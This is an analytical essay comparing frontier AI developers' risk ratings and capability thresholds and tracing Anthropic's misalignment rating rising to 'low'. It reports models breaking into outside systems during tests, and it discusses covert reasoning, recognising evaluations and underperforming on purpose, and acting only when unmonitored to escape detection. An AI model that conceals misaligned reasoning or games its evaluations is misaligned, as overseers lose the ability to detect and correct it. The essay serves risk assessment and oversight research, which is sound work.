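# Whether frontier AI developers' risk ratings will rise together, and what a shared moderate-risk tier would require

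## Risk ratings, capability thresholds and the meaning of "moderate"

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, publish judgements of how dangerous their own systems are. Some concern ability, such as whether a model can help a person with modest training make a biological weapon. Others concern the danger that remains after the developer has put safeguards in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates this remaining danger in words such as "very low" and "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims or reasoning that its developer and a reasonable person would reject) as "low rather than very low".

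The next rating up would presumably be "moderate". If one developer's rating rose that far, would its rivals' ratings rise too, and what should they all do then? Developers do not currently rate the same thing in the same words, although the question assumes they do.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of an if-then safety policy in 2023. Under such a policy, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer applies stated safeguards or stops. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

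### Ability, remaining danger and response

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats three easily confused matters as separate steps of one procedure: what a model can do, how much risk remains after safeguards, and what the developer must do in response. Staff first assess what the framework calls inherent risk by testing whether the model has reached a listed capability level, without taking safeguards into account. This test yields a finding about a *capability threshold*. Staff then apply safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and assess the residual risk. This second assessment is the counterpart of Anthropic's *risk rating*. A governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The *response* is whatever the developer must do as a result, from adding a filter to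 holding back a release.

Two models can cross the same capability threshold and still warrant very different risk ratings. Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, each train a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, so both have crossed the same threshold. Ash runs its model only on its own servers, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and vets every customer who asks for an exemption. Birch publishes its model's weights online, where anyone can train out the refusals. An assessor would rate Ash's remaining risk "very low" and Birch's much higher. If a stranger then publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that reliably gets around Ash's filter, Ash's rating should rise that same day, even though its model's capabilities have not changed.

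A single developer may also assign a higher risk rating in an area where its models remain below a capability threshold than in one where they are strong but safeguards are already running. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment covering all of the company's models, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge and ran behind the company's enhanced safeguards. Anthropic judged that the same model had not yet reached the worrying level of ability for novel weapons, but rated that risk higher, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Two other entries in the same summary probably explain the higher rating. Novel weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, by a route that Anthropic called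 inherently uncertain, and the only safeguard it listed against them was continued monitoring of capabilities.

### Three vocabularies

The oldest of the three policies' latest versions came out more than a year before the newest. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach when it published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026.

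| Developer and version | Words for what a model can do | Words for the danger that remains | What follows at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), novel ones (CB-2), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "Very low", "low"; no fixed ladder in the policy | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, plus a recommendation that every developer make a strong argument for safety |
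| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Risk "sufficiently minimized", or not | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, covering weapons, cyber attack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Residual risk acceptable, or not | A residual-risk assessment; at a Critical level also a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) |

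Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for known weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1, at the point where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. CB-2 is far more demanding because the model must replace scarce experts, allowing a well-funded team to complete a project that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but, in Anthropic's judgement, does not reach CB-2.

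The automated-research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same two capability levels, High and Critical, for all its Tracked Categories, the areas of ability that OpenAI watches most closely. As METR quotes the policy, a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one brings a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI previously used more levels, then "streamlined" them to these two. METR records that OpenAI's o1-preview model had reached the earlier "medium" threshold because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats.

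A finding at either level concerns only a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model, but this finding did not show how much risk would remain with safeguards in place.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to create a path to severe harm if nobody took precautions. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. One of these covers a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

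### Which words match

The developers' thresholds match most closely in biology. Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's Critical level for weapons all describe a model that helps people without much skill or money. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, which are nearly the same baseline. Google DeepMind's level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and actors with medium resources, and it requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Still, a model that crossed one of these thresholds would probably be near the other two.

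Google DeepMind and OpenAI use "Critical" for different levels of capability. Google DeepMind's Critical level for weapons corresponds to OpenAI's High. OpenAI's Critical is closer to Anthropic's CB-2, but the match is loose because a model can meet OpenAI's definition either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or by running the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat with no human involved. The second route covers already regulated agents, which CB-2 does not.

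A three-way comparison isn't possible for cybersecurity, because only OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is about cyber attack, although the company's system cards report cyber tests at length.

The definitions are close again for automated research. Google DeepMind asks whether AI can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost, while Anthropic allows a factor of five in cost. Both recommend protecting the weights of such a model at about level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Responses may be easier to align than ratings, since the two developers already cite the same external scale, at least in this area.

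Even when developers' definitions match, applying them takes a good deal of judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its research threshold, as then defined, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", though he granted that most of them come out well. He agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, stays below CB-2 and tentatively accepted "low" for misalignment, but he objected to the finding on automated research. He reported that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

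That estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considered reasonably close in capability. It is also unclear what the factor measures. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of AI progress, which the policy distinguishes from researchers' productivity because doubling the inputs to research need not double the results. Under a July revision, the threshold would not count as crossed if progress held steady or slowed, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Careful people could look at the same acceleration and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

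The developers' terms for residual risk match least well. Only Anthropic grades it by degree. Google DeepMind decides whether residual risk is acceptable, and OpenAI decides whether safeguards have sufficiently minimized it, which are both yes-or-no judgments. Taken literally, neither company's rating could follow Anthropic's up to "moderate", because neither policy has a graded scale. Someone would have to translate between the policies' terms to compare the ratings.

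### Absolute and marginal risk

A translation would also have to settle whose risk the rating describes. Anthropic's February Risk Report defined *marginal risk* as the risk that its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. It defined *absolute risk* as the level that would exist across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The July policy uses "absolute risk" a little more loosely, for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. The two uses are compatible if one assumes that every company has the same remaining risk.

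Marginal risk can be much lower than absolute risk. Suppose five developers each have a model that would let the same attacker succeed. If one withdraws its model, the attacker can use another, so all five can truthfully report that their marginal risk is close to zero. The absolute risk is still the full risk of the attack.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, noted that publishing both assessments lets Anthropic signal its view of industry-wide risk. But an absolute rating describes a hypothetical industry of Anthropic-like companies, so a rise to "moderate" would be evidence about a rival only to the extent that the rival's models and safeguards resemble Anthropic's.

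Google DeepMind mixes the two measures in its test for misuse. When it decides whether the residual risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider marginal risk by looking at what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. An "acceptable" from Google DeepMind and a "low" from Anthropic can therefore measure different things, even for two equally capable and equally protected models.

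### What "moderate" means, and what it would have to mean

No common definition of "moderate" exists. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, has moderate, high and critical thresholds, and sets the moderate one by how much a model helps towards a particular threat scenario. Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and its medium level for weapons describes a model that gives some help to an expert with doctoral training who is developing a known threat. Both are grades of ability, as OpenAI's old "medium" seems to have been, and none of the three corresponds to a rating one step above Anthropic's "low".

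Public rules do not supply the missing definition either. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, but each company chooses its own tiers.

Anthropic's policy uses the word "moderate" in its threshold for misaligned systems, where it describes a model's capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. Anthropic attaches extra duties to only one level of overall risk, "high". If it finds that systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must publish an analysis covering its competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the marginal argument plays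 a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These duties concern disclosure and approval and do not require the company to stop. A change from "low" to "moderate" would not trigger them.

From here on, the *moderate tier* means a hypothetical level, common to all frontier developers, at which the absolute risk remaining after safeguards is above "low" but below the level at which work must stop. No developer's existing grade can substitute for it, and someone would have to define both its limits. Anthropic's policy does not put a number on "low". One model for the upper limit is Meta's policy, under which the company would stop development if a system reached the policy's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared,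 but that count predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

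## How a rating rises: Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models is the only one of its kind that outsiders can follow from report to report. The rating was "very low" in October 2025, and Anthropic raised it to "low" in August 2026. The company kept it at "low" in its system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and, in November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reasons for raising the rating are the nearest thing to evidence of what a rise to "moderate" would take.

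### From a practice run to a raised rating

Anthropic began the series to practise for duties it might later have over what its models do on their own. Until then, requirements in its safety policy had taken effect mainly because of the risk of people misusing the models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announced a trial assessment in October 2025. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) weighed evidence up to 20 August about Claude Opus 4's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, and found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied the same verdict to Opus 4.1 and extended it to future models within a stated scope.

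In February 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The risk was sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model might plant a weakness in code or spoil the data on which Anthropic trains a successor. Because the harm is indirect, it is hard to estimate. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the probability of a global catastrophe by roughly 50% or more in relative terms. If that probability were 2% (an invented figure), such sabotage would raise it to about 3% or more.

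In an April 2026 update, apparently written for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models". "Very low" covers a range, so Anthropic could report a higher risk without changing the label. Anyone who tracks only the label will miss changes within that range.

Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the risk it was rating. In February it counted innocent mistakes that a model makes in high-stakes situations. In April it left out "honest mistakes", and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report excludes them too. August's "low" therefore covers fewer kinds of failure than February's "very low", so the rise would be at least as large under the February definition. Mowshowitz objects to the exclusion because he thinks much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was incidental harm that no model was aiming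 at.

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, with a cut-off date of 15 July. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported the higher misalignment rating. Accounts of the other ratings conflict, especially on automated research, the risk that AI speeds up research and development so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for security specialists, says that rating stayed at "low", with less confidence than before. But February's summary table gives that rating as "Very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was low as of August.

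In the table below, the February ratings are Anthropic's own. The August ratings follow Axios, METR and the blog post.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Raised, but no higher than low |
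| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with no rise reported |

According to the blog post, two ratings rose. If August's "low" for automated research is exact, three rose, and only the rating for novel weapons, already "low" in February, did not change.

### How the August argument works

The August misalignment assessment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an internal system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Mowshowitz describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but says the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

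The argument starts with single computations inside a model. According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes, a computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or at odds with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The computation doesn't have to be observable, so silent scheming counts even if the model then produces a harmless-looking answer.

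Anthropic then defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, less whatever its safeguards prevent, and divides the main part of it among three kinds of misalignment:

- *Known* misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- *Unknown pervasive* misalignment has escaped notice although it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing ought to have exposed it.
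- *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to have plausibly missed them.

The risk from each kind of misalignment is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm expected if it does and by the share of that harm left unmitigated. The total risk is the sum for all three kinds.

Anthropic rates the factors in words rather than numbers. Known misalignment exists, but Anthropic considers the expected harm low and likely to be mitigated. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks mitigation would be only "somewhat likely" if it did exist. For context-dependent misalignment, it judges the expected harm low and mitigation likely, but is less confident in this than in its claim about pervasive misalignment.

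Numbers make the structure easier to see. Those in this table are invented, including the units of harm.

| Kind of misalignment | Models hide their conduct poorly | Models hide it better |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.02 × 100 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
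| Total | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The total triples, although no model has become more destructive. Most of the increase comes from pervasive misalignment, where better concealment raises two factors. Safeguards catch less, so the unmitigated share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of misalignment doubles because a clean test result is now weaker evidence against it. Suppose one model in ten is pervasively misaligned, and testing exposes 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If testing exposes only 80% of them, the chance is about 2%.

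An assessor who still thinks the left-hand column is probably correct can also reach a higher figure just by becoming less certain. If they give the right-hand column a one-in-five chance of being correct, the expected total is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.12, which is 40% higher than the left-hand column's total of 0.8.

Anthropic seems to have raised its rating in roughly this way in August. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held that its claims still supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios links the change to that summer's cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since an incident can make an assessor less confident in an argument without refuting any particular step.

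Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and pointed out that Anthropic could hardly have given a lower one. The three kinds of misalignment cover only what arises naturally in training. Anthropic separately assesses the risk that somebody engineers misalignment on purpose, and rates that risk "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it could not have been rated "very low", whatever the rest of the argument supported.

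### The claim about concealment

Most of the reasoning depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get misaligned reasoning or conduct past the company's checks. In February, Anthropic also listed Opus 4.6's limited ability in long software tasks as a reason to think it could not do much damage. None of the eight main claims in August concerns that limit. The case has shifted from the models' limited abilities towards their inability to act undetected, which is harder to check from outside the company and probably harder from inside too.

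According to Mowshowitz's summary, the evidence for the claim is that the models are bad at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Nearly all of this evidence comes from evaluations, which are least reliable in the case that matters most, because a model with strong covert abilities might recognise an evaluation and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic concedes that it may have underestimated these abilities, and that many of its other claims fail if it has.

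Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, highlights Anthropic's admission that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how the company oversees them better, than its researchers believe. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests, but its ways of measuring whether a model has noticed a test are imperfect.

The models' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence. Mowshowitz lists among the August disclosures that Anthropic had, to more than a small extent, exposed its models' reasoning to grading during training. When training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write good-looking reasoning, which makes the text a poorer guide to what the model is computing. The report also includes an assessment by Claude, which raised the related worry that a developer that knows what it will measure tends to end up with models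 that fit the measurement. Claude is an unusual reviewer because it is also the subject of the risk assessment, but its comment here counts against the favourable conclusion.

Anthropic's case for its safeguards relies heavily on the argument that a model would have to plan at such length to cause even one catastrophe that monitoring would catch it at least once. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being noticed (another invented figure), the chance that ten attempts all go unnoticed is only about 11%. But a model that could tell when nobody was watching would choose those moments to act, and the tenth attempt might then add nothing to the chance of discovery.

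Mowshowitz replied more bluntly that Anthropic had failed to notice its own models breaking into outside systems during tests until it went back through old records, and asked how sure it could be that it would notice next time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) records that this search missed a further case, which turned up in August, and that a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search is reassuring about the past and shows that Anthropic can find such conduct when it looks hard, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would find it in time.

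He has two other objections that seem to merit weight. The first is that if pervasive misalignment existed, Anthropic had by assumption failed to detect it, and a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it never detected. "Somewhat likely" therefore looks generous, and the largest term in the invented example depends on that factor. The second is that Anthropic may have missed some routes to disaster. It considers eight, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control, and argues that each is improbable or containable. But Anthropic thought of these eight in advance and prepared for them, so ruling them out gives limited assurance about a ninth. It would give more if the eight were a fresh sample that the safeguards had not been built around.

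### The missing biological filters

Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In February, it had based its lower rating on the enhanced safeguards around Opus 4.6, including real-time classifiers (automatic filters that screen conversations for dangerous content) and manual vetting of anyone who wanted an exemption.

Anthropic disclosed in August that exchanges with its contractors had run without bioweapons filters for eleven months, and it downgraded its February self-assessment, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the security blog post, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

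The figure of 133 million counts exchanges without a filter, not attempts at misuse, and on its own it is weak evidence of how much harm was likely. But February's rating was already too favourable when Anthropic published it, because the safeguards it described did not cover everything they appeared to cover. Anthropic's models did become more capable between the two reports, but that was not why the February rating was wrong. A developer could presumably move to "moderate" in the same way, after an audit found a gap in its own safeguards, while its rivals' ratings stayed the same.

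### What METR's reviews add

METR has reviewed parts of these reports since the pilot, on terms that have varied considerably. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had shared an unredacted text (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later draft.

Its sharpest criticism concerned automated research. In February Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research and development, and it listed continued monitoring of that ability and checks for dangerous goals as its safeguards. The section was five pages long, compared with about forty-five for sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk could still be "very low", but readers outside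 the company have little besides the report's argument to judge by.

Anthropic responded by planning revisions to its public report. When METR (2026) announced its review in May, it released the original and updated versions of the review together and said it expected Anthropic to make the changes that the updated version anticipated. The finding of inadequate support also appears in the updated version, so the planned changes do not seem to have settled the matter.

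The October 2026 review of the August misalignment section drew on much less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes to wording, clarity and method but changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

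According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which seems to refer to this review, METR questions the methodology and affirms that the risk is low. This agreement has some value, because reviewers with only the company's document can still check whether its reasoning holds and whether the evidence, as described, would support the conclusion. But they can't check whether the description is accurate, so they would have missed a gap like the one in the biological filters unless Anthropic had already found it and included it in the document. The veto also limits what readers can learn, even if it is never used, because they would not know about a review that was never published.

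By November METR had better terms of access. For its review of the August section on automated research, it received a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, as part of a wider assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible because only the second is about capability alone. The fuller access led to a disagreement about capability that a reader of the public report alone would have had trouble substantiating.

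Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not done so, and said that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time.

### What evidence would justify "moderate"

Anthropic came closest to naming such evidence in February, when it gave two examples of how the likelihood of serious sabotage depends on how people use a model. Sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely. It would be "highly plausible" if organisations routinely let models run significant technical work with very little oversight, as they might a senior engineer. The likelihood in the second case would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals, even intermittent ones, and on how well people monitored them.

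Anthropic attached no rating to either case, and practice has since moved towards the second. Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reprinted, includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Claude could lead a task under close supervision, so the figure does not show that the company has reached the "highly plausible" case, but it suggests that the amount of oversight per task is now worth publishing.

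The August report has a list of limitations that could serve as a set of warning signs. Anthropic names four ways in which its conclusion might be wrong:

- models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes;
- relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow;
- models may recognise tests more often than it believes;
- some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

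A confirmed case of any of these would be a reason to reconsider "low". The strongest reason would be a model that had hidden a harmful plan from monitoring during ordinary work, because that would undercut the claim about concealment and, with it, much of the rest of the case. Confirmation that models often recognise tests would be a weaker reason, because it would make the favourable evidence less valuable without adding unfavourable evidence. No one knows how many such findings would justify "moderate". In the invented example, a rise from 0.8 to 2.4 would change the rating only if someone had set a threshold between the two values.

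Whoever draws the line will be tempted to move it, a problem Mowshowitz describes with capability thresholds. He expects a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act with caution when a model is plainly dangerous but has crossed no threshold. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. "Moderate" is even easier to adjust because it has no definition, and at present the company that would face the consequences of that rating also decides when it applies.

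Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August edition left out everything from the month before publication. If a common tier depended on such reports, it could come into force well after the risk had risen. The tier would also need to allow for ratings that rise as this one did. Anthropic grew more doubtful of an argument while still standing by its individual claims, and that change would not have met a trigger that required proof of a dangerous model.

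## When each developer reached comparable thresholds

A developer can be said to have "crossed" a threshold after several kinds of event. Sometimes it tests a model and finds that it has the capability the threshold describes. More often the results are close, and the developer turns on the safeguards because it can't rule the capability out. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Levels, as a warning that a model may soon reach one. If all of these count as crossings, the developers appear to have crossed at about the same time in at least one domain, but counting only outright findings leaves much less to compare.

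The table gives the main dated findings. "Precaution" means that the developer applied a threshold's safeguards without finding that the model had crossed it.

| Domain | Date | Developer and model | What the threshold describes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | Precaution |
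| | 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Precaution |
| | 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold for help with weapons | Alert reached |
| | August 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | A limit on behaviour, not ability |
| | February 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Critical level for help with weapons | Not reached |
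| | April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1, known weapons | Likely crossed |
| | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2, novel weapons | Not crossed |
| Biology and cyber | September 2025 | Meta, Code World Model | Frontier risks beyond those already present | None found |
| Cyber | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Precaution |
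| | February 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Critical level for help with attacks | Alert reached, level not reached |
| | April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | No threshold in its safety policy | Withheld from public release |
| | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical | Could not rule it out |
| | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical | Crossed |
| | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Tier 2: fully autonomous operations | Not crossed |
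| Automated research | February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High: like a research engineer for every researcher | Not reached |
| | February 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Critical levels for AI research | Not reached |
| | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI progress at twice its earlier pace | Not met, "uncertain" |
| | 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, the company as a whole | The same | Met, by expectation |
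| Misalignment | August 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Lies in fewer than half of test cases | A limit on behaviour, not ability |
| | February 2026 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Enough stealth and self-awareness to undermine control | Not reached |
| | 14 August 2026 | Anthropic, models up to 15 July | A rating of remaining danger | Raised to "low" |

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name at the time for a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not determined that Opus 4 met the weapons threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* goes further, describing ASL-3 as protection for models that had met the threshold.

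That was enough to rule out Anthropic's older safeguards under the policy in force that month, which allowed them only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. So the May date marks when Anthropic lost its safety margin, which may have been well before any model actually crossed a threshold.

OpenAI followed 56 days later. On 17 July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other software, as High in biology and chemistry. It too acted as a precaution, and said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fifteen days later, on 1 August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported in the model card that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons.

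This took 71 days from first to last. Since the underlying definitions are close, it is the best evidence that competing developers reach comparable thresholds at about the same time. But all three were reporting that they had become less sure, and their later findings are further apart. Google DeepMind judged in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the Critical level for weapons, more than six months after its own alert. Anthropic reached the opposite finding for Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Section 2*, hugobowne's third-party summary of the system card, gives that finding as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed". By September, Anthropic was stating, with some uncertainty, that Claude Fable 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities.

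Google DeepMind's models may have been less useful to a would-be attacker, or the company's threshold may be higher because it requires additional expected harm at severe scale. The published findings don't distinguish between these explanations.

No developer in the table has crossed the harder threshold for novel weapons, and that crossing may be harder to date. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with teams of specialists, some of them working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's answer. Without a stated number, two developers with identical test results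 could declare the crossing a year apart.

The other two developers can't be placed on this timeline. To pass xAI's acceptance test, Grok 4 had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A model could learn much more biology and still pass if it kept refusing. Meta concluded in September 2025 that Code World Model, an openly released programming model, posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. That judgement covers only added risk, so readers can infer little from it about what the model could do.

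### Cyber operations

OpenAI has the clearest record here. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High on 5 February 2026, again as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The move from High to Critical took 208 days, the last 25 of them after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro within weeks of GPT-5.3-Codex and reported that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold, which put it near the Critical level but still below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold by June 2025. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without having shown that the model was High. The two developers' findings differ less than they seem to, because two assessors could reach them about the same model.

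Anthropic is harder to compare because its safety policy has no cyber threshold, but it has held a model back. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from public use altogether. He says Anthropic withheld it because anyone with a credit card could have used it to find zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) in essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser.

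A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. If Mowshowitz's description of Mythos Preview is accurate, the model was at least close to meeting the first criterion in April, about five months before OpenAI's finding about Astra. It is unclear from his description whether the model could have done the work without human help.

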